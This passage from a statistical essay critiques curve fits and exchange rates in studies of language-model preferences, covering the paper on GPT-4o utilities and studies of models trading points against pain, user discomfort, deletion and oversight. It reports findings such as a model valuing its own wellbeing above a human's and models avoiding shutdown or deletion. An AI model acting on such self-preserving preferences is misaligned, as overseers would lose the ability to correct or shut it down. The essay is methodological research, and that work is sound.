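This is a probit link whose slope can differ from pair to pair. The variances don't affect the point of indifference, because the probability is one half exactly when the two means are equal. The link therefore affects exchange rates only indirectly, by influencing the estimated means.

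The paper's main claim is that these choices are coherent, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. On pairs left out of the fitting, GPT-4o's utilities predicted the preferred option 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers.

The exchange rates needed one more step. The researchers wrote outcomes that contained an amount, such as a number of people from a given country whom someone saves from a terminal illness, and estimated a separate utility for each amount. Then, for each good X, they fitted

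U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

to those utilities, and dropped any good for which the mean squared error was above 0.05. To find the rate between two goods, they looked for the amounts at which the two curves have the same height. They reported that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives for that of 1 atheist. They also reported that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

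Averaging over the two orders in which the options are presented affects these rates more than it might seem to. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. At $3,000, it answered "A", the first option, in both orders. The researchers interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging turns it into 50%. They found that averaging made the utilities predict choices better, which supports that reading. But if the model also answers "A" in both orders at $2,500 and $4,000, the average is 50% there too. The price of the car is then a range, which a smooth curve will reduce to a single figure.

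In the version published at NeurIPS in late 2025, Mazeika and colleagues moved the exchange rates to an appendix and left a short summary in the main text, which mentions biases toward particular populations and a preference for AIs over animals. The abstract still refers to cases where AIs value themselves over humans. They added the comparison with random answers, which is evidence about whether the choices are coherent but not about whether a log curve fits them. They also added a limitation that could affect the rates. The prompts do not state a baseline, so models can answer relative to different ones. If a model's baseline already includes a cure for cancer, for example, it may assign little utility to news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues say this caused little distortion in practice but means that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable.

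### The rate between two log curves

With two fitted log curves, N units of good A are worth the same as M units of good B when

a_A ln N + b_A = a_B ln M + b_B

Solving for M gives

M = N^(a_A/a_B) · exp((b_A − b_B)/a_B)

If the two goods have the same slope a, the exponent on N is 1 and the rate M/N is exp((b_A − b_B)/a) for every N. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with N, so a statement such as "one A is worth ten B" is incomplete unless it includes the amount at which it holds.

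For example, if U_A = ln N and U_B = 0.8 ln N + 0.7, then N units of A equal M units of B when ln N = 0.8 ln M + 0.7. For N = 1, ln M = −0.7/0.8 = −0.875, so one A equals 0.42 B. For N = 1,000, ln M = (6.908 − 0.7)/0.8 = 7.760, so 1,000 A equal about 2,344 B.

| Units of A | Equivalent units of B | B per unit of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 33 | 33 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 132 | 1.32 |
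| 1,000 | 2,344 | 2.34 |

The model seems to favor B below 33 units and A above 33. Two researchers could fit the same curves to the same answers and reach opposite conclusions about which value the model favors, because one used a single life as the reference amount and the other used a thousand.

The direction of the comparison matters as well. If one A equals 0.42 B, one might expect one B to equal 1/0.42 = 2.4 A. The curves give e^0.7 = 2.0 A, because this time the reference amount is one unit of B. The February 2025 version describes its rates as reciprocal and mentions combining forward and backward comparisons, but one-unit rates are reciprocal only when the slopes are equal. Averaging the two directions would hide the difference without removing it. (If the goods are people, 0.42 B is also an extrapolation, since no prompt can offer to save 0.42 of a person.)

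Small slopes exaggerate the exchange rate between two goods. If both goods have slope a, and the model's utility for one is higher by 1 at every amount, the rate is e^(1/a), which is 2.7 when a is 1, 7.4 when a is 0.5 and 55 when a is 0.25. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people will therefore appear to value nationalities very differently, even if nationality has only a moderate effect on its choices. A rate of 10 to 1 could mean that the country has a large effect or that the number has a small one, and readers need the slopes to tell which.

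All of this assumes a log axis, and a linear axis can give a different exchange rate from the same utilities. Suppose saving 10 people has an estimated utility of 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and saving 1,000 people has a utility of 3 in group A and 2 in group B. A log curve and a straight line can both fit each group's two points exactly. On the log axis, each tenfold increase adds 1 to the utility, so one person in group A is always worth ten in group B. On the linear axis, each extra person adds 2/990, so making up the gap of 1 takes 495 more people in group B, however many are in group A. Ten people in group A are then worth 505 in group B, a rate of about 50 to 1, and 500 are worth 995, about 2 to 1.

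A third amount would help distinguish the log curve from the straight line. At 100 people, the utility for group A is 2.0 on the log curve and 1.2 on the straight line, a gap large enough to detect. Mazeika and colleagues had estimates at several amounts, so they could check the axis, and this became one of the main points in the debate about their rates.

### The debate about the log fit

In a detailed public discussion of the paper, which included its first author, one critic accepted that there are theoretical reasons for both Thurstonian models and log utility, but saw a large leap from the method to the claim that GPT-4o is willing to trade 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Someone reading that claim without context might expect GPT-4o to recommend such sacrifices when advising on a military conflict, to multiply Japanese lives by 10 when comparing charities, or to accept ten times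 as many workplace deaths in an American company as in a Japanese one. Researchers could test each of these behaviors in simulation, but the critic thought the paper's results provided very little evidence about any of them.

The first author replied that the log curves fit the utilities very well and that the analysis leaves out goods with poor fits, so very little fidelity is lost. This answers the narrower worry that the log step distorts the utilities. A log curve that passes close to estimates at several amounts is evidence for a log axis over that range, whereas the straight line in the example above would have missed badly at intermediate amounts. But the critic's point was mainly about how far answers to a survey question carry over to advice and decisions, which a good fit to the survey answers cannot show.

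A good fit to utilities can still give an inaccurate rate, because computing the rate involves an exponential. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in utility. That error changes the rate by a factor of 1.6 if the slope a is 0.5, and by a factor of 3.1 if a is 0.2. Random errors partly cancel when the curve is fitted to many points, but systematic errors do not. For example, a curve that is too high at small amounts for one good and too low for another would give the wrong rate for a single life. Excluding poor fits keeps the worst curves out of the published rates, but it also introduces selection bias by favoring goods that happen to suit the log form.

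Another critic reran some of the experiments with the released code and found that the estimated utilities were sometimes in the wrong order, with $600,000 ranked above $800,000 in one case. It seemed very unlikely that the model preferred less money, since it chose correctly when asked directly. The critic suspected noise from estimating a separate utility for every amount, and pointed out that if the utility of one sum is too high, so are the utilities of whatever the researchers compared with that sum. The critic proposed fitting the log curve directly to the choices, which would need far fewer parameters, or at least requiring that more of a good thing never have a lower utility than less of it. A pilot experiment could first check whether this second assumption holds.

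The first author gave three answers. Estimating free-form utilities first lets researchers test whether they follow a log curve, which was not guaranteed. A direct fit would be clumsy because it would still need a variance for every outcome. Finally, some swaps between neighboring amounts are normal with noisy data. When the researchers compared every pair instead of a sample, the dollar amounts often came out in the right order, and the first author recalled that the two sets of utilities had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97.

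I think the first author is right about the order of the steps. A researcher who builds the log curve into the first fit cannot see that the utilities depart from it. The weaker proposal, which only requires utility to rise with the amount, avoids this problem. It leaves the shape of the curve open, so it would reduce the noise and still allow a test of the log form.

The correlation is weaker evidence of accurate exchange rates than it seems, because it covers the whole list of outcomes. When a list runs from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact, the correlation can be very high even if neighboring amounts of the same good are out of order. An exchange rate depends on small differences between similar outcomes, and those differences are where the errors occur.

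Doing both fits would not be hard. The direct version replaces μ(x) in the Thurstonian formula with a_X ln N + b_X and can use one variance per good, which avoids most of the clumsiness. With ten goods at eight amounts each, it needs 20 parameters for the means instead of 80. If the direct fit predicts new choices as well as the free-form one does, the log curve is adequate and its rates will be more precise. If it predicts them worse, comparing the curve with the free-form utilities will show where it fits poorly.

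### The effects of wording and reasoning

The critic who reran the code also tested a different wording. In the original question, the model chooses whether it would prefer a state of the world in which some people from one group are saved or one in which some people from another group are saved. Neither option includes what happens to the people in the other. In the new wording, each option listed who would be saved and who would die. The estimation method stayed the same.

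| GPT-4o exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths made explicit |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

(The original wording gave 6.2 and 5.9 in this rerun, compared with roughly 10 in the paper.) The curve was the same in both columns, so the difference between them comes from the wording and perhaps some sampling noise. The order of the groups did not change, but most of the apparent inequality disappeared.

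The critic suggested that models may treat the options as two pieces of news instead of a choice about whom to save. For example, news that doctors saved an American from malaria is partly bad, because it implies that malaria is spreading in a country that has hardly any. A model could rank that below the same news from Nigeria without valuing American lives any less.

The first author replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, so utilities could reasonably change once the prompt spelled out the alternative. The first author also argued that a terminal illness, unlike malaria, is common everywhere and conveys no such news, and that the comparison already implied that only one group would be saved. Both parts of this reply are hard to accept together. If the original question clearly implied that the other group would die, stating it should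 not have reduced the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. If it did not, the published rates compare pieces of news, and it is misleading to describe them as trades of one life for another.

According to the first author, letting models reason before answering shifted the exchange rates in the same direction, bringing them much closer to 1. The author took this to mean that a model does not have a single utility function. The original rates therefore describe immediate one-letter answers, and may be a poor guide to models that reason first, as many now do by default.

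Wording had similarly large effects on the hotel prices. When Reusens and colleagues mentioned only that the user had access to the club, without describing its breakfasts and cocktails, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A longer and more flattering description of the harbor view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. All of these figures come from a logistic model with linear price, so the curve caused none of the changes. For comparison, switching from a log to a linear axis in the confidence dilemma raises the exchange rate by 74%.

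The studies that changed the wording kept one curve throughout, so they don't show that wording always matters more than the curve. To separate the two effects, a researcher can fit the answers to each of two wordings on both a log and a linear axis, which gives four exchange rates. If the rates differ mainly between axes, the researcher can fix this by testing more amounts. If they differ mainly between wordings, testing more amounts will not help, and the researcher has to decide which wording matches the question they want to answer.

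## What if the answers do not rise smoothly from never to always?

Every standard link produces a curve that climbs steadily from 0 to 1, but language models' answers often don't. They may level off at a plateau, jump from one extreme to the other between neighboring stakes, turn back after they have switched, or stay the same at all stakes. Changing the link fixes none of these problems. If the answers jump, the 50% point lies between those two stakes, and one or two extra parameters can describe a plateau. But there is no 50% point if the answers stay flat, and there may be two if they turn back. Fitting software will usually print an intercept and a slope anyway, so a meaningless 50% point can look just like a sound one.

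### The price of inconvenience

Cedro and colleagues found most of these patterns when they put a price on users' discomfort. They told six models to act as an assistant and answer only "Yes" or "No" to an offer of money. In return, the user would wait longer for an appointment, walk to a new location, wait longer for food, or take a painful but harmless electric shock. For a fixed amount of each discomfort, they raised the reward from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 logarithmic steps and asked five times at each step, at temperature 1. They then fitted a logistic curve to the answers and used the reward at its 50% point as the price. To see how much the price varied, they repeated the fit on 2,000 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same answers.

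| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60 minutes' hunger | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

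Most models switched sharply from refusing to accepting, so most of these prices describe a real change in behavior. Mixtral is the main exception. It refused the shock at any price and accepted any reward for going hungry, so in those two columns the table can give only a bound. (The paper's averages count the refusal as a price of €1,000.)

Some models also accepted a reward and then refused a larger one. Refusals clustered at €10, €100 and €1,000, most noticeably for DeepSeek when the user had to wait and for Llama when the user had to go hungry. Every model also had at least one scenario in which it turned down or undervalued money that came with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often called such an offer suspicious. Letting the models reason first reduced both oddities but made the boundary between refusing and accepting noisier.

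The paper plots rewards on a log scale but does not state whether the regression used euros or log euros. The choice hardly matters when a model switches cleanly from refusing to accepting, because neighboring rewards were only about 10% apart. A model that refused €0.91 and accepted €1.00 would have a price of about €0.96 on either scale. The choice matters a lot when a model refuses a large reward. Suppose a model refuses everything up to €5.25 and accepts everything from €5.75, except that it always refuses €1,000. A logistic fit always predicts as many total acceptances as there are in the data. On a log scale, it makes up for the refused reward by moving the 50% point up one step, to about €6. On a linear scale, €1,000 is so far from the other rewards that the slope falls to nearly zero. The 50% point moves to about €39, and the curve gives a 41% chance of accepting ten cents.

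DeepSeek's price for the wait was €1.82 and Llama's price for hunger was €4.19, with bootstrap standard deviations of €0.10 and €0.40. If both models also refused €1,000 in the 60-minute offers, a regression on plain euros is unlikely to have produced prices this low and stable. It therefore seems more likely that the regression used log euros.

The bootstrap measures how much the answers would vary in a repeat with the same curve and rewards. Llama's price for the wait had a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.0 to one decimal place, but even with a perfectly clean switch, the price could lie anywhere in the gap of several cents between the last refusal and the first acceptance. The bootstrap also does not detect whether the curve has the wrong shape.

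### Flat lines

Cedro and colleagues took their definition of a "price" from the pain game of Keeling and colleagues. In the game's pleasure version, picking 3 still earned the most points, but picking 2 brought a momentary pleasure rated from 1 to 10. For three of the nine models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, the regression gave the same slope, −1.26, with a p-value of 0.999.

The three slopes match because each model picked 3 in all 50 runs at all ten levels of pleasure, so the regression received the same 500 answers each time. With such data, the likelihood keeps improving as the intercept grows, and nearly any slope fits equally well. The software stops once the improvement becomes negligible, so the slope it reports depends on where it started and when it stopped. The confidence interval for the corresponding odds ratio ran from zero to infinity. In the pain version,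 three models that never picked 3 all received a slope of +1.27, again with a p-value of 0.999. Neither the size nor the sign of these slopes describes the models' behavior.

Answers that vary a little can be more misleading, because the output then looks like an ordinary estimate. Suppose a model reveals the secret in about 30% of its answers whatever the loss, so the score is about −0.85 at every loss. If sampling noise produces a slope of 0.01 per unit of stakes, the 50% point is 0.85/0.01 = 85 units. With a slope of −0.01, it is −85.

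*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reports several fitted switch points that fall outside the stakes scale. The study replaced pain and pleasure with consequences for the model itself: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, human oversight and free time. It tested eight models on each consequence, asking 50 times at every rank from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo's switch points included 68.83 for oversight and −51.07 for free time. Neither slope was statistically significant, but a switch point can fall outside the scale even when the slope is significant. Slopes were significant in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and the paper's table puts the switch point outside the scale in seven of those. For example, GPT-5's choices changed by at most six percentage points under the threat of reduced computing power, yet the fit gave a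 significant slope and a switch point of 16.42.

For a flat line, it is better to report the choice probability and the tested range, and to say that the answers never crossed 50%. If the final scores are available, the logit margin may reveal more. A fall in the margin from 12 to 8 barely changes the answers, but it shows that the stakes have some influence.

### Sharp steps and separation

Suppose a researcher tests the confidence dilemma at only two losses, and the model keeps the secret in all 50 answers at $300 and reveals it in all 50 at $500. Statisticians call this complete separation because a single cutoff divides all the answers that keep the secret from all those that reveal it.

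No finite slope maximizes the likelihood of such data. For example, consider a logistic curve on a log axis with its 50% point at $387, midway between the two losses on that axis. With a slope of 20 per tenfold increase in the loss, the chance of getting exactly these 100 answers is 0.003%. The chance is 31% with a slope of 40 and 99.8% with a slope of 100, and it keeps rising toward 100% as the slope grows. Once the curve is almost vertical, moving it anywhere between $300 and $500 makes no difference to the fit, so the data narrow the 50% point only to that interval. The same happens with the other standard links and on a linear axis.

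A milder version, quasi-complete separation, occurs when the answers are mixed at one stake but unanimous on either side of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to this in the pain game. It always picked 3 at pain levels 1 and 2, did so in 15 of 50 runs at level 3, and picked it only three more times in the 500 runs, twice at level 5 and once at level 6. Without those three answers, the estimated slope would have been infinite instead of −2.79. They also make the curve fit the other answers less well. A logistic curve with the reported slope gives a 92% chance of picking 3 at level 2 and 40% at level 3, where the observed rates were 100% and 30%.

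Standard software can give badly misleading results for separated data. In *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) fit a logistic regression to a survey of trips to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited. Fee-paying had a coefficient of 15.98, a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, so an analyst might well drop it as irrelevant.

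Studies of language models have handled separation in conflicting ways. When Keeling and colleagues described pain in words instead of numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers separated, and they reported no coefficient. Mikaelson and colleagues assigned a p-value of zero whenever separation made their software fail. When the threat was deletion, they reported switch points of 0.50 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 4.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, each the midpoint between two neighboring ranks. They interpret the second to mean that the model avoids deletion only once its probability reaches 50%, but the switch could lie anywhere between ranks 4 and 5.

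Separation can arise by chance or because the model really switches abruptly, and collecting more answers at the same stakes removes it only in the first case. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) simulated dose-finding trials in which the dose had no effect. Separation occurred in 18% of trials with 49 participants, 3.4% of those with 98, and none of those with 490. Even a very large dataset can produce infinite estimates, however. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) describes them in a probit model with about 5.5 million observations.

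The most useful response to a real step is to test stakes inside the gap. If the model always keeps the secret at $390, the interval shrinks to between $390 and $500, and each further test can cut it roughly in half. But unanimous answers are weaker evidence when there are few of them. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate of acceptance could still be as high as 45% after five refusals in a row, compared with 6% after 50.

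### Penalized and Bayesian fits

Under complete separation, the data still give an interval for the 50% point of a trade-off curve, but an analyst who needs a finite slope has to use information from outside the data. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) states that complete separation makes meaningful estimation impossible in a model of yes-or-no choices, which is too pessimistic for a trade-off curve.

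The most common method is due to David Firth. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood alone, it maximizes

log L(a, b) + ½ log det I(a, b)

where I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the answers could pin down a and b. As the curve becomes vertical, the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, the information shrinks toward zero, and the second term falls without limit, which rules out an infinite slope. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) illustrates the effect with ratings of basketball teams from a Bradley–Terry model. A team that lost every game would have no finite rating without the penalty, and neither would an outcome that a language model rejected in every comparison. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) proves that finite estimates exist for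 the logistic link and extends similar results to other links.

With only two stakes and a logistic link, the penalty has the same effect as adding half an answer of each kind at each stake. In the separated example, the rate becomes 0.5/51, or about 1%, at $300 and about 99% at $500. The scores are then −4.6 and +4.6. On a log axis, the 50% point is $387 and the slope is 42 per tenfold increase in the loss.

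| Answers at each loss | Penalized slope | 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | $387 |
| 50 | 42 | $387 |
| 500 | 62 | $387 |

The slope keeps growing with the number of answers, even though the model behaves identically in all three rows. Such estimates therefore do not show that one model switches more abruptly than another, especially if the studies used different numbers of repeats. The 50% point is steadier, but its exact position within the interval depends on the scale of the axis. On a linear axis it would be $400.

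In a Bayesian fit, the analyst states the outside information as a prior distribution for the slope and intercept. With separated data, the resulting distribution for the 50% point lies mostly inside the interval, while the distribution for steep slopes largely repeats the prior. An analyst should therefore try several priors and report an interval for the 50% point as well as a single number. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) reported such an interval for human participants who were offered money to put up with a slower device. The 95% interval for the offer at the 50% point ran from 1.54 to 3.02.

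*Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) warns against a third approach, common in econometrics, of dropping the variable that causes the separation. In a graded dilemma that variable is the stake, so dropping it would leave no curve to fit.

### Reversals

The pain game shows how much one reversal can harm the fit. On the verbal scale, Command R+ picked 3 in nearly every run for the five mildest levels, up to "intense" pain. It did so in 10% of runs for "very intense" pain and never for "extremely intense" pain. But for "excruciating" pain, the highest level, it picked 3 in every run.

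The fitted slope was −0.55 per level, with a p-value below 0.001. A logistic curve with that slope, placed to match the counts, gives the following probabilities of picking 3:

| Level of pain | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | 100% | 77% |
| Very intense | 10% | 65% |
| Extremely intense | 0% | 52% |
| Excruciating | 100% | 39% |

The curve puts the 50% point just above "extremely intense", a level at which the model never accepted the pain. The answers crossed 50% twice, once between "intense" and "very intense" and again just before "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the model did not recognize "excruciating" as the worst item on the list. If so, reordering the levels would remove the reversal. But choosing an order because it makes the answers rise steadily would also hide any real reversal.

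Refusals can produce a reversal, or even an entire trend. Claude 3 Opus never picked the pleasurable option on the verbal pleasure scale. It refused to play in 39 of 50 runs for "intense" pleasure, in all 50 for "extremely intense", and then in only 17 for "exhilarating". The analysis grouped refusals with the answers that gave up points, so the highly significant slope of −0.82 looks like a growing willingness to give up points for pleasure. Plotting refusals separately would show that the model rejected certain prompts and did not trade points for pleasure.

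Mikaelson and colleagues classified 22 of their 48 combinations, or 45.8%, as having "unstable" transitions, and they conclude that current models lack unified preferences. The figure probably overstates how often the models really reversed. To count as steady, the observed rates had to move in one direction, or stay level, at every step from rank 0 to rank 10. If a model's true rate is 98% at two neighboring ranks and it gives 50 answers at each, there is about a one in three chance that the observed rate will move the wrong way between them. A model with a smooth curve can therefore easily end up in the unstable group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 100% to 0% under the threat of restricted capabilities, and the paper classifies that response as unstable and the trade-off as weak.

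A better check is to collect new answers at the stakes where the reversal appeared, using a second wording as well. If the reversal persists, the researcher can fit the rising and falling parts separately or report the observed rates. The refusals that Cedro and colleagues found at round numbers call for a similar test at €99 and €101, which would show whether the refusals depend on the amount or on how it is written in the prompt.

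### Plateaus

A curve can level off because the model sometimes refuses, because it ignores the stakes under some wordings, or because its final action does not always match its answer. Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment produced a plateau of the last kind, at about 98%. To allow for plateaus, we can add two parameters to the general formula:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(a + b·g(x))

Here γ is the lower plateau and 1 − λ is the upper one. When both γ and λ are zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary curve. With a logistic link, the 50% point is where

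a + b·g(x) = ln( (0.5 − γ) / (0.5 − λ) )

so it coincides with the usual −a/b only if the two plateaus are equally far from 0 and 1. If either γ or λ is 0.5 or more, the curve has no 50% point.

Leaving out a plateau distorts the rest of the curve. Suppose that in another version of the confidence dilemma, the model reveals the secret in at most 90% of its answers. Its true curve is logistic on a linear axis, has a slope of 0.01 per dollar, and reaches the midpoint between its plateaus at $400. A researcher collects 100 answers at each of five losses and fits several curves by maximum likelihood.

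| | $200 | $400 | $600 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 11% | 45% | 79% | 90% | 90% | |
| Logistic, linear axis | 32% | 45% | 59% | 81% | 99% | $474 |
| Logistic, log axis | 16% | 47% | 68% | 87% | 97% | $423 |
| Log-log, log axis | 12% | 50% | 71% | 86% | 95% | $397 |
| Logistic, linear axis, plateau at 90% | 11% | 45% | 79% | 90% | 90% | $422 |

Fitted without the plateau, the linear logistic curve has a slope of 0.0028, less than a third of the true value. An ordinary logistic curve steep enough to match the rise between $200 and $600 would make revealing the secret virtually certain at $2,000, which would make the ten answers that kept the secret at that amount extremely improbable. The fitted curve is therefore flatter overall.

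The curve on the log axis now misses the observed rates by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 on the linear axis. The log-log link fits better still, making the observed answers about 40 times as probable as the logistic link does on the same axis. The log axis imitates a plateau by compressing large stakes, and the log-log link does so by approaching 1 slowly. An analyst who compared only these three curves would therefore wrongly conclude that the model responds to ratios and that its link is asymmetric.

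Here the plateau distorts the price of a confidence less than it distorts the slope, because the tested losses fall on both sides of the 50% point. The price is distorted far more when the plateau is below 50%. If the model reveals the secret in 20% of its answers at $100 and 40% at both $1,000 and $10,000, an ordinary logistic fit on a log axis gives a price of about $36,000, even though the answers give no evidence that the model would ever reveal the secret more than 40% of the time.

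To estimate a plateau, you need answers at several stakes beyond the point where they stop changing. If the researcher in the example had stopped at $600, the plateau would not have been visible. Llama 3.1 405b's data from the pain game stop too soon in this way. The model picked 3 in 88% of runs at pain level 8, 64% at level 9 and 68% at level 10. That rate may have levelled off at about two thirds or been about to fall further, but the scale ended at level 10.

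Fitting each wording and option order separately may make the extra parameters unnecessary. If the model always keeps the secret when that option comes first, but responds normally to the loss when that option comes second, averaging the two orders creates a plateau at 50%. An extra parameter would fit that average well but hide that half of the prompts did not measure a trade-off.

### Whether the switch depends on the incentive

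Even a clean switch may have little to do with weighing the two sides. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Twelve small open-weight models each received offers of 10 to 50 points. In the standard game, a responder that rejects an offer gets nothing. In a second version, it gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder maximizing its points should reject any offer below 40.

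Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, put its threshold there. It was the only one trained to reason, and it rejected offers from 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted those of 40 and above. Two models' thresholds rose but not to the right place, two fell, three stayed the same, and three models had no identifiable threshold in the second version. One of these last three, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejection would have earned 40. The twelfth model, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the standard game but had one at 30 points in the second version, close to where people typically start rejecting low offers in the standard game. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a boundary memorized from published experiments.

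These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the proportions may not apply to larger ones. A responder that cared about fairness might also reject 40 points, so a threshold above 40 might not be an error. But accepting 10 points instead of 40 is hard to explain as an ordinary preference, and a curve fitted to one version of the game would not have shown it.

The researcher could run a similar check on the confidence dilemma by replacing the secret with a much more serious one and fitting the curve again. If the model is weighing the secret against the loss, the 50% point should rise. If it stays at $316, the model may be reacting to the size of the number in the prompt, in which case $316 would not measure the weight it gives to either secret.

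## How far can a fitted curve be trusted beyond the tested stakes?

Even when a model's answers rise smoothly and respond to the incentive, a curve fitted to them can be badly wrong about stakes outside the tested range. For example, a researcher might want to estimate how large the loss must be before the model breaks the confidence in 99% of its answers. Eight curves that fit the two known rates exactly give estimates from about $1,480 to $37,100. Toxicologists faced the same problem when they tried to estimate safe doses of carcinogens from animal experiments, and larger experiments did not solve it. Researchers who study language models are better placed because they can often test the extreme stake itself.

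### The 99% point of the confidence dilemma

Write s(P) for the score that a link assigns to the probability P. The score is a straight line on the chosen axis, so we can measure how far the 99% point lies beyond $1,000 in multiples of the distance between the two tested stakes:

t = (s(99%) − s(80%)) / (s(80%) − s(20%))

For the logistic link, the three scores are 4.595, 1.386 and −1.386, so t = 3.209/2.773 = 1.157. On a linear axis, the tested stakes are $900 apart, and the 99% point is 1,000 + 1.157 × 900, or about $2,040. On a log axis, they are a factor of 10 apart, and the 99% point is 1,000 × 10^1.157, or about $14,400.

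| Link | t | 99% point, linear axis | 99% point, log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.532 | $1,480 | $3,400 |
| Probit | 0.882 | $1,790 | $7,600 |
| Logistic | 1.157 | $2,040 | $14,400 |
| Log-log | 1.569 | $2,410 | $37,100 |

The logistic and probit links give the same 50% point, but on the log axis their 99% points differ by almost a factor of two. The choice of axis affects the 99% point even more. With the logistic link, the 99% point is seven times as high on the log axis as on the linear axis, even though the 50% point is lower ($316 against $550).

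### When the rare answer is the one of interest

We can also estimate how often the model would still keep the secret at a loss of $10,000. On the log-axis logistic curve, the odds that it reveals the secret are 4 to 1 at $1,000 and grow 16-fold with each tenfold increase in the loss. At $10,000 the odds are 64 to 1, so the model would have a 1 in 65 chance of keeping the secret.

| Link | Secret kept at $10,000, linear axis | Secret kept at $10,000, log axis |
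|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | effectively never | 0.0009% |
| Probit | effectively never | 0.6% |
| Logistic | 2 in 10 trillion | 1.5% |
| Log-log | 1 in 1.7 billion | 3.0% |

When a third party stands to lose $10,000, these curves all put the chance that the model reveals the secret at about 97% or more, so any of them will predict the usual answer. The choice of curve matters for estimating how often the model stays silent. Over a million such conversations, the log-axis logistic curve predicts about 15,000 silences, the complementary log-log curve predicts nine, and the linear logistic curve predicts none.

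At small losses, revealing the secret is the rare answer, and the linear axis gives the more alarming prediction. For a loss of $10, the linear logistic curve predicts that the model will reveal the secret in 16% of its answers, compared with 1.5% on the log axis. An analyst who picks the linear axis to be cautious about betrayals over small sums will therefore greatly underestimate how often the model stays silent when the loss is large.

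### Why answers in the middle do not determine the tail

The choice of link and axis determines how quickly the chance that the model keeps the secret shrinks as the stakes rise. On the linear logistic curve, once that chance is small, every extra $100 divides it by about 1.36. Going from $1,000 to $10,000 takes 90 such steps, which reduce the odds by a factor of about a trillion. The log-axis logistic curve reduces them by a factor of 16 over the same interval. With the probit and complementary log-log links on a log axis, the reduction gets larger with each tenfold increase in the stakes. All of these curves are compatible with both tested rates.

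More answers inside the tested range do little to distinguish the log-axis logistic and probit curves. Between $100 and $1,000 they are so close that, even at the loss where they differ most, a researcher would need about 67,000 answers for the gap to reach two standard errors. At a loss of $10,000, about 650 answers would be enough.

A large sample can also make the extrapolation look more reliable than it is. With 100 answers at each of the two losses, an approximate 95% interval for the logistic 99% point on a log axis runs from $5,300 to $39,000, which includes the probit estimate. With 10,000 answers at each loss, it runs from $13,000 to $15,900. This narrower interval excludes the estimates from every other curve in the table, but the extra answers provide no evidence that those curves are wrong.

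### Mantel and Bryan's probit rule

In 1958 the Delaney Clause, an amendment to US food law, banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Idahosa-Taylor (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships*, credits Mantel and Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute with the first alternative to this rule. Their paper, *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), argued that no experiment can prove a dose absolutely safe. If 100 treated mice develop no tumors, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% assurance. They suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety". Showing directly that a dose meets this standard would take about 460 million tumor-free mice, so they had to extrapolate.

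They did not trust the fitted slope for this purpose because nobody can test whether it continues down to such low doses. They also warned that large groups of animals in one part of the curve can produce narrow intervals in another part, which give a false sense of security. The 10,000 answers above have the same effect.

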